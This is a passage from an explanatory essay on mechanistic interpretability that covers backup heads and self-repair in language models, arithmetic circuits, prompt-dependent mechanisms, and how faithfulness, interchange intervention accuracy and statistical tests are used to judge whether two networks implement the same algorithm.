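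A level of description is worth choosing if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The Chinese Remainder account predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will learn for a new value of *n*, while the distinction between Clock and Pizza does not. But the account leaves out how the network combines the angles and whether the logits depend on *a* − *b*, so it can't predict that a Pizza network reduced to one circle will fail on numbers nearly opposite each other on that circle while a Clock network won't.

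Networks that match at the level of Clock and Pizza can still differ in ways that matter for some purposes. Sager and colleagues changed how training distributed the learning signal among neurons. This raised the number of neurons effectively in use from about 154 to 254, in a layer of 256, but did not change whether the networks passed the tests for the wave-based algorithm. Networks that used more neurons coped better when the researchers deleted some at random. Networks that used fewer later learned modular subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting neurons they had hardly been using.

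## Language models with redundant, backup and input-dependent mechanisms

Some networks trained on modular addition run the Pizza algorithm on several circles at once, and a few may mix it with the Clock. Language models learn many more tasks and have far more components, so they could combine mechanisms in more ways. If a model uses more than one mechanism to reach its answers, there may be no single algorithm to compare with another model's. These diagrams show three ways this can happen, where A and B are two mechanisms in one network.

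- Parallel mechanisms: input → A and B → combined result → answer
- A backup: input → A → answer; with A removed, input → B → answer
- Input-dependent mechanisms: some inputs → A → answer; other inputs → B → answer

Network 3, which combined Networks 1 and 2, has parallel mechanisms. We can also build networks with a backup. Let *m* be the output of Network 1, and let *r* be the output of a reserve network that also computes exclusive or. The combined network outputs

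m + ReLU(r − m)

On all four inputs, *m* equals *r*, so the ReLU unit stays at 0 and *m* alone gives the answer. If we set *m* to 0, the unit outputs *r* and the answer is still right. Networks 4 and 5 have the same main path, but Network 4 uses a second copy of Network 1 as its reserve, and Network 5 uses Network 2.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed backups in a language model while studying indirect-object identification (IOI). In the GPT-2 small circuit, three "name mover" heads perform the last step by copying the name that appears only once to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that had begun to affect the output directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these heads had behaved much like name movers,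 two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the repeated name.

The name movers seem hardly to matter if we judge by this ablation alone. Network 5 is the clearest example of this problem. Its main path produces every answer, but removing either the main path or the backup alone changes none of the answers. The network fails only when we remove both.

Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the three name movers reduced the right name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the backups were held at their normal outputs so that they could not respond, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The backups were already contributing before the ablation, so the real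 case is less clear-cut than the diagram.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew after the name movers were removed. This score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score based only on the intact model did so 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. They also proved that measurements of single components in an intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a useless component. In Network 5, for example, the ReLU unit outputs 0 on every input, as a dead unit would.

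A circuit that omits the backups can still reproduce a model's ordinary behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the model and checking whether the two still matched. Their 26-head circuit, which includes the backups, did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's normal lead.

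### Self-repair in other models

Later work found compensation, now usually called self-repair, well beyond this task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

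For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though damage can spread to later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late feedforward layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

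Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They defined

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so ablation measures less than half of the head's direct contribution. The model partially repaired the ablation of many heads in later layers. The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

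Rushing and Nanda think self-repair, which makes ablation underestimate a head's importance, is only a limited problem for finding circuits. Heads differ so much in importance that an underestimate usually won't make an important head look unimportant. This argument is weaker when we compare two models. If one model repairs 70% of the damage from ablating a head and the other repairs 20%, a head that does the same job in both will look much more important in the second.

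### A mechanism or a by-product?

Some of the repair seen after removing a head is a side effect of normalisation rather than a learned response to damage. Before computing the output, a language model divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a head often reduces that size, so the division leaves the remaining activations larger than before. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

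They also found neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If a head adds *x* to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, the net effect is 0.3*x*. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works roughly like this. They studied models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families as these judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength, λ. A value of 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. The contribution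 of most later units they examined followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when λ is 0, and γ is the slope. Take a unit with own = 1 and γ = −3. It contributes −2 normally and +1 once the signal is gone. Someone running an ablation study would conclude that the unit had compensated for the lost signal, although it follows the same law in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative slope counterweights. Of 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed this law, and all seven were counterweights.

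A straight line doesn't by itself show that a unit was active before the damage. When the answer is 1, the backup unit in Network 5 also follows a straight line, since ReLU(1 − *m*) rises steadily from 0 to 1 as *m* falls from 1 to 0. Some counterweights clearly counted against the verdict in the intact model, which is better evidence that they were already active. One neuron in Gemma contributed −2.1 before any intervention and ended at +3.9. For the four newer models, though, this evidence comes from a single task and a single word position.

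Normalisation also plays a smaller part in the newer studies. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to it. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its usual values, the IOI backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance. These figures don't contradict the earlier 30%, because the studies measured different responses. Reversing a neuron's signal also doesn't necessarily shrink the activations the way removing a head does.

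Why training produces such units is less clear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it, so dropout can't be necessary. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that each layer refines a provisional result from the layers before it. A later head would then copy a name only if no earlier head had done so. In support, they found that backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, and that some heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input. However, heads that handle basic steps such as induction don't seem to have backups, which counts against the idea.

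*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in undamaged models. In five of seven families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. In the OLMo models, the pattern was absent early on and grew during pretraining, so it is learned. The pattern makes it more plausible that compensation is part of ordinary computation in these models. But it can't explain the IOI backups, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without it.

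### Several routes to one sum

Arithmetic is the best-studied case of parallel mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each middle or late layer were enough to keep performance high. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180. Other rules concern a single operand, such as whether it is even. Each neuron slightly boosts some answers, and their combined effect favours 158.

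To test this, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy more. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of one coherent algorithm.

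In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1, and concluded that all three add with a version of the Clock. The models represent a number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and along a line, which together form a kind of helix. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position in the prompt. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers read the answer from it.

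They checked this by running GPT-J on the wrong sum and restoring the activations for the right number. Restoring the real activations raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. Restoring only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard summary with the same number of dimensions. This is good evidence that the model uses the helix, but weaker evidence that it uses the Clock algorithm in particular, because the Pizza algorithm could also produce a helix for *a* + *b*.

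The two accounts may largely describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 will respond to answers with certain last digits, and one that reads the line will respond to a range of sizes. This looks like a collection of separate rules when each neuron is described individually, but like one procedure when the neurons are described by the quantities they read. The rules predict which problems the model will do worse on when particular neurons are missing, while the helix explains why the rules take their forms. Neither account describes a perfect method, since GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right.

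According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study Anthropic published that year found that when its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, one pathway estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. For 47 + 38, if the first pathway narrows the answer to between 80 and 89 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 85. *Modular Arithmetic* also found groups of neurons in a range of other models that produce the digits of an answer separately and in parallel. Intervening on one group could change its digit.

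These pathways are parallel but not redundant, since neither gives 85 alone. We can treat them as two steps of one algorithm that run side by side. In Network 3, by contrast, each part fits a complete algorithm for the task. There is also some doubt about the pathways in Claude, because the study traced them in a more readable replacement model that only approximates the original. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes this method.

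### When the prompt changes the circuit

A model might also use different mechanisms for differently worded versions of one task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits for 1,000 examples of a task depended on the prompt's template and overlapped little between templates. It concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

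Low overlap can be misleading, though, because circuits also change when only the sampled examples change. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the two kinds of change in models that rate text. In one case, the circuits found before and after rewording the instructions shared 74.9% of their edges, while circuits from two halves of the same data shared only 65% to 70%. The new wording therefore had no visible effect beyond sampling noise.

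A stronger test is whether a circuit found with one version of a task reproduces the model's behaviour on another version. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits passed this test in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In some pairs, neither version's circuit worked for the other, which is better evidence for different mechanisms than a difference in edges. None of the pairs of arithmetic variants failed in both directions like this.

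Other results suggest that part of the mechanism is shared across prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two styles of prompting shared an average of 73% of the heads that represent the task, and that these heads produced the same outputs for both styles. When Makou and colleagues exchanged activations between prompts with common words and prompts with rare words, 81% to 99% of the effect was preserved. Whether wording changes the mechanism therefore seems to depend on the task and the kind of change.

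### What happens to the criteria

Backups don't affect a comparison of outputs, since Networks 1, 4 and 5 agree on all four inputs. Comparing weights or whole graphs distinguishes the three networks, even though the extra parts never change an answer in normal use. Measures of activation similarity also include the backup's hidden units, whether or not their values reach the output.

The causal test has a less obvious problem, because an interchange intervention can trigger a backup just as an ablation can. Network 1 passed every test for the algorithm "O and not A" ("*a* or *b*, and not both"), but Network 5 fails some. For example, when Network 5 runs on (0, 1) with h1 in the main path set to its value from (0, 0), the algorithm predicts 0 and the main path gives 0. But the reserve still gives 1, so the backup unit activates and the network outputs 1. With the same alignment map as before,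 Network 5 matches the algorithm's prediction in 78 of the 96 interventions, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81%.

The algorithm describes how Network 5 gets all its ordinary answers, but a researcher could easily read that score as evidence against the algorithm. If we hold the backup unit at 0 during the swaps, all 96 succeed. Network 4 passes without this step if we assign both copies of h1 to O and both copies of h2 to A.

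Backups also complicate Sun and Toneva's congruity score. For this score, researchers make variants of a network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour. A dormant backup looks like such a component, so researchers who don't know about it may alter it and count the result as another implementation of the same algorithm.

Averaging over prompts can hide a model's use of different mechanisms on different inputs. Suppose a model follows a candidate algorithm on 80% of prompts, and on the rest uses another method that matches the predicted outputs half the time. If interventions swap activations only between prompts in the same group, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 90%. A model that follows the algorithm slightly imperfectly on every prompt could have the same score.

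### Same main path, different backups

Whether Networks 4 and 5 run the same algorithm depends on what we want the comparison to cover.

One approach is to compare the networks only in normal operation. Networks 4 and 5 then match each other, and both match Network 1. This suits anyone who wants to predict ordinary outputs, and as McGrath and colleagues point out, the ablations that reveal self-repair never occur when a model is in use. But normal operation is harder to define in a real model. The IOI backup heads contribute to the answer before anything is ablated, and they copy names in other text, so whether they count as part of the main path depends on which sentences we include.

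Networks 4 and 5 differ if we include behaviour under damage, though removing the main path isn't enough to show it. If we also set the second hidden unit of the reserve to zero, the two networks fail on different inputs, as Networks 1 and 2 did. This matters to anyone hoping to delete an ability from a model by removing the components responsible, since a backup may restore it. The drawback of this criterion is that each added component doubles the number of possible ablations. Wang and colleagues' circuit seemed complete until they searched for the worst cases, so a claim that two networks are the same under damage needs a list of the damage it covers.

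We could also describe each network as a mixture of mechanisms and compare each mechanism's share. This works well for networks that use the Clock algorithm on some circles and the Pizza algorithm on others, because two networks with slightly different proportions count as similar. But a mechanism has a definite share only if the effects of different mechanisms add up. In the IOI circuit they don't, because the backup heads matter much more once the name mover heads are removed.

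Shares also don't show which inputs each mechanism handles. Suppose Network 6 has a third input, *c*, and follows Network 1's steps when *c* is 0 and Network 2's steps when *c* is 1. Network 7 does the reverse. If *c* is 0 half the time, the two networks have identical shares but never use the same steps on the same input, which an input-by-input comparison would show.

Comparing networks input by input is difficult because one input is not enough to identify an algorithm. An interchange intervention takes values from a second input, and if the model processes that input with a different mechanism, the swap may fail for that reason alone. In practice, researchers have to compare groups of inputs, such as all prompts with one template, and check that swaps work within each group.

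The most useful way to compare networks with backups is to test them both in normal operation and under specified damage. We can test the main paths while holding the backups at their normal values, then remove the main paths and test the backups alone. Networks 4 and 5 pass the first test for the same algorithm. In the second test, Network 4's backup passes for "O and not A", while Network 5's passes for "*a* and not *b*, or *b* and not *a*".

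## How much mismatch a shared algorithm can tolerate

Network 5 matched the algorithm "O and not A" in only 81% of interventions because of the backup we had built into it. Trained networks usually fall short of 100% too, often for unknown reasons. Any criterion for "same algorithm" therefore has to allow some error, and the verdict depends on how much error it allows and how it combines the errors.

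### Average and worst-case error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, relaxed the exact definition of causal abstraction. Instead of requiring the network's translated state to equal the causal model's after every intervention, they measure the distance between the two. In a simplified notation, the error for a network L and a causal model H is

error(L, H) = max over *i* and *x* of distance( τ(L*ᵢ*(*x*)), H*ω(i)*(*x*) )

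where *x* is an input, *i* is an intervention, and τ and ω translate states and interventions as before. H is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if this error is at most α. Setting α to 0 gives exact abstraction again. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance open, because one researcher may care about a variable that another ignores.

Using the maximum error guarantees that no intervention the definition covers has an error above α, but it also means a single bad case can determine the result. If inputs have probabilities, one alternative is to average the error over inputs while still taking the worst intervention. Another is to use the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size, which is useful when small errors are acceptable. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) averages over both inputs and interventions, and counts each answer as right or wrong.

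These measures give very different results for Network 5. It fails 18 of 96 interventions, so its average error is 19%. If we always set O to 0, H predicts 0 for every input, but the backup makes the network output 1 for two of the four inputs. The error for this intervention is 50%, and no other intervention has a higher error. In the worst single case, the error is 100%.

Averaging the mismatch over detailed interventions is often reasonable. Beckers and colleagues point out that someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't mean to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, even if the average temperature is right. They suggest weighting each detailed intervention by how likely someone is to use it to carry out the high-level one. In tests on networks, the choice of test inputs sets these weights.

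A small error at one level can also be large at another. Suppose H fits one network exactly, and a second network's activations always stay within α of the first's. H then fits the second network within *k*α, where *k* is the largest factor by which translating activations into H's variables can magnify a difference. If those variables are yes-or-no, *k* can be very large, because a tiny difference in activations near a cut-off can flip a variable's value.

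### Two networks at 90%

Suppose H has one intermediate variable and there are 1,000 inputs, of which 100 contain a negative number. Networks 8 and 9 both answer every input correctly. We then swap the variable between every pair of different inputs. Network 8 fails in a random tenth of the swaps. Network 9 fails exactly when the base input contains a negative number.

| Network | IIA, no negative number | IIA, negative number | Overall IIA | Overall IIA if half the bases had a negative number |
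|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |

Network 9 follows H exactly on inputs that we can describe in advance and does something else on the rest, so it has an input-dependent mechanism. No such restriction on the inputs makes Network 8 match H any better.

The two networks also differ from each other more than either score suggests. With only two possible outputs, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

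agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2·e_both

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of interventions that each network fails, and e_both is the share that both fail. Here e_both is 1%, so the networks agree on 82% of interventions. If their failures never coincided, they would agree on only 80%. With more than two outputs the minimum is still 80%, but networks that fail together can also give different wrong answers.

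We would have to require each network to agree with H on at least 95% of interventions to guarantee that any two networks that pass agree with each other on at least 90%. Requiring 90% agreement directly between the networks, without H, would not give a transitive relation, for the same reason as in the argument from gradual change.

### Exact fit on some of the inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an explanation with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or completely misleading. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* had earlier addressed this by finding the largest set of inputs within which every swap succeeds. That set would contain 900 inputs for Network 9 but only about 40 for Network 8, because two inputs can't both be in the set if even one swap between them fails. Pîslar and colleagues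 consider this too rigid and instead combine several causal models, applying each to the inputs it fits.

GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10, learned to do so perfectly. One candidate algorithm adds the first two numbers, stores the result and then adds the third. Others begin with a different pair, or store one number unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) could find each number separately up to layer 4, and only the complete sum by layer 11. In the layers between, every candidate with a real intermediate step matched the network only partly.

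To combine the candidates, Pîslar and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. For each candidate, record which swaps between inputs succeed.
2. Choose a minimum IIA.
3. For each candidate, collect as many inputs as possible while keeping the IIA within that set above the minimum.
4. Assign the largest set to its candidate, and repeat with the inputs that remain.
5. Leave any other inputs to a trivial model that stores only the final answer, and so always fits.

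An explanation's coverage is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Coverage rises as the required accuracy falls. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated short logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", which have 64 possible forms. When the researchers required an IIA of 100%, the candidates in one group each covered at most half of the inputs, and a combination of two covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, although each of its parts covered less than half. When they required only 80%, every candidate covered all the inputs, so all of these algorithms would have passed at that cut-off.

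The coverage figures are probably somewhat too high, because the procedure picks inputs based on which swaps succeeded. It used all 64 expressions for this selection, leaving none to check it on. A rule that picks out the inputs in advance, such as "contains a negative number" for Network 9, would be stronger evidence. If we compare two networks this way, the same candidates should also cover roughly the same inputs in both.

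### How researchers score circuits

When researchers have a circuit but no causal model, they usually report its faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is typically the right answer's lead over a wrong one. They measure this lead in the full network (N), with everything outside the circuit ablated (C), and with everything ablated (∅). If the three leads are 3, 2.5 and 0.5, the faithfulness is 2/2.5, or 80%. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 348% for a circuit in a small Pythia model and 7% for one in a Gemma model.

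In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the method used to measure it. They listed six choices that researchers make, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace the original activations with, and whether to treat word positions separately. Seven earlier studies each combined these choices differently.

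They then rescored the circuit for indirect-object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100%. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and also when they ignored word positions.

The percentage recovered even depended on whether it was calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. If we average the leads first, the circuit recovers 89% of the model's lead. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On some IOI prompts, the percentage was in the tens of thousands.

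An average can also hide prompts where the circuit and the model give different answers. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the worst cases. In one, a model had to name the next parameter in a piece of code and correctly chose "node", while its circuit chose "file", a word from the prompt that supplied the replacement activations. But in a task about years, the model and its circuit still had the same first choice on one of the worst prompts.

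Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly determines the task. Setting activations to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply it. If activations are instead replaced with their averages, that information remains and the circuit only has to choose which name. They found the same problem in a compiled network, where one connection carried only word positions. That connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, but not when the replacement comes from another input, because the positions are the same in both inputs. Once they used the same ablation to define the right circuit and to search for it, three automatic methods recovered it perfectly.

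Two networks' scores are therefore comparable only if researchers make the same choices for both. MIB fixes the replacement input for each prompt and measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes. It reports the area under the resulting curve, which is larger for circuits that perform well, and the area between the curve and 100%, which grows with any departure from the full model. The second is better for comparing algorithms, since a circuit that outperforms its model isn't doing the same thing. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that filtering out components with unstable effects helped in a competition based on MIB, so better methods can remove some of the noise. The software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports results for several ablations instead of one.

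Faithfulness, a standard score for circuits, can still rank them wrongly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size, judging each by its performance on new prompts. In most tasks, this meant how often the circuit gave the model's own answer, even when that answer was wrong. Among circuits from four automatic methods, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. A separate test altered known circuits by exchanging some of their components. For a task about comparing years, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zero.

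The second figure partly reflects differences between two kinds of ablation, because Geng and colleagues always measured performance using activations from other prompts. But errors also arose in the first test, where both measurements used activations from other prompts. Restoring selected activations from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors chosen for the purpose, so the altered surroundings were at least part of the cause.

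### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced a single score with tests that a circuit can pass or fail. The three strictest ask:

- Equivalence: do the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often?
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, does the remaining network's performance tell us nothing about the full model's?
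- Minimality: does removing any connection from the circuit matter more than removing one from a random path added to it?

Two circuits in compiled networks passed all three tests. A circuit for induction passed independence and minimality, and one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and for comparing years failed all three. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and half of those in the year-comparison circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

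Passing either of the first two tests is weaker evidence than passing the third, because a circuit passes them when the data don't show a difference. A small sample makes a difference harder to detect, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often the tests miss a real one. The equivalence test also ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit that is far too confident on half the prompts and far too hesitant on the other half would pass.

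More flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. So a circuit can fail every strict test and still be much more faithful than a random one.

### What to compare a score with

A threshold such as 90% means little unless we know what else would reach it. The simplest alternative is a model that predicts that swaps never change the answer. For "O and not A", the predicted answer matches the original answer in 54 of the 96 interventions, so pairing O and A with dead units would give an IIA of 56%. That makes Network 5's 81% less impressive, and the network gives the predicted answer in only 24 of the 42 swaps that should change the answer. More generally, unless a detailed algorithm predicts the same interventions better than a simpler one, its extra detail has no support.

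Rival algorithms of similar complexity are a harder test. In the hierarchical equality network, the candidates scored either 52% or at least 99%, so almost any cut-off in between would separate them. In the logical task, the cut-off would have to be above 80% to separate the candidates.

Random baselines show how much of a score comes from the method. For IIA, the baseline is the same search repeated on untrained networks, where flexible maps sometimes scored over 80%. For circuits, it is a set of random circuits of the same size. All 75 circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted beat 100 random sets of connections, but this is a fairly weak test because a random set may not even link the input to the output. Shi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by building their random circuits from complete paths.

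*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how overlap scores can mislead without such a baseline. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs, and compared an ordinary model with a sparse one, in which 75% of the weights were zero. The lists of the ten most important attention heads in each model had an overlap of 0.67, where 1 means identical. But many heads had tied scores, and the program picked tied heads in numerical order. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.03. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. Even a high overlap may mean little if random selections score almost as high. Extracting a circuit twice from one model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size in the sparse model gave 0.75 to 0.77.

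Retraining a network from different seeds shows how much its score normally varies. If ten copies score between 86% and 93% against H, a network of another design that scores 88% falls within the normal range. The copies may have learned different algorithms, so researchers should check them against rival algorithms too. Networks with a built-in algorithm can suggest how well a correct circuit should score. Geng and colleagues report that in ten of the networks made by Gupta and colleagues, the known circuits gave the full network's answer on 97% to 100% of new prompts. A circuit that scores 90% on a similar network has probably missed something.

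A defensible threshold is therefore a margin over these comparisons that is fixed before the test and is larger than the sampling error. A score of 90% on 100 randomly chosen swaps, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 94%.

### Are shared errors better evidence?

Suppose two networks each get 900 of 1,000 sums right. They must share at least 800 right answers, whatever algorithms they use. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect them to miss about 10 of the same sums and rarely give the same wrong answer. If they instead give the same wrong answer to 60 sums, and many of those answers omit a carry, as in 27 + 64 = 81, they probably share a faulty way of carrying. Shared errors are better evidence of a shared algorithm than shared right answers because each sum has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. Researchers have used the same reasoning to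 infer children's subtraction rules from their mistakes.

Shared errors can be evidence of a shared algorithm, but *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* discarded this evidence by considering only examples that the network labelled correctly. Networks can also share errors because they learned from the same mislabelled examples or because some inputs are hard for any method. One check is to train a network with a known, different algorithm on the same data. If it makes the same mistakes, they are weak evidence of a shared algorithm. With only two possible outputs, two wrong answers to the same input always match, so the only evidence from errors is which inputs the networks get wrong.

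Making different errors is weaker evidence that two networks use different algorithms. Both can follow the same steps imprecisely, and small differences in their weights can then determine which inputs each gets wrong.

Failures under intervention can also reveal something that H leaves out. If we pair O and A with the main path only, Networks 4 and 5 fail the same 18 of 96 interventions. Each scores 81% against H, but they agree with each other on all 96. The shared failures are good evidence that both networks have a backup, but they don't show that the backups differ.
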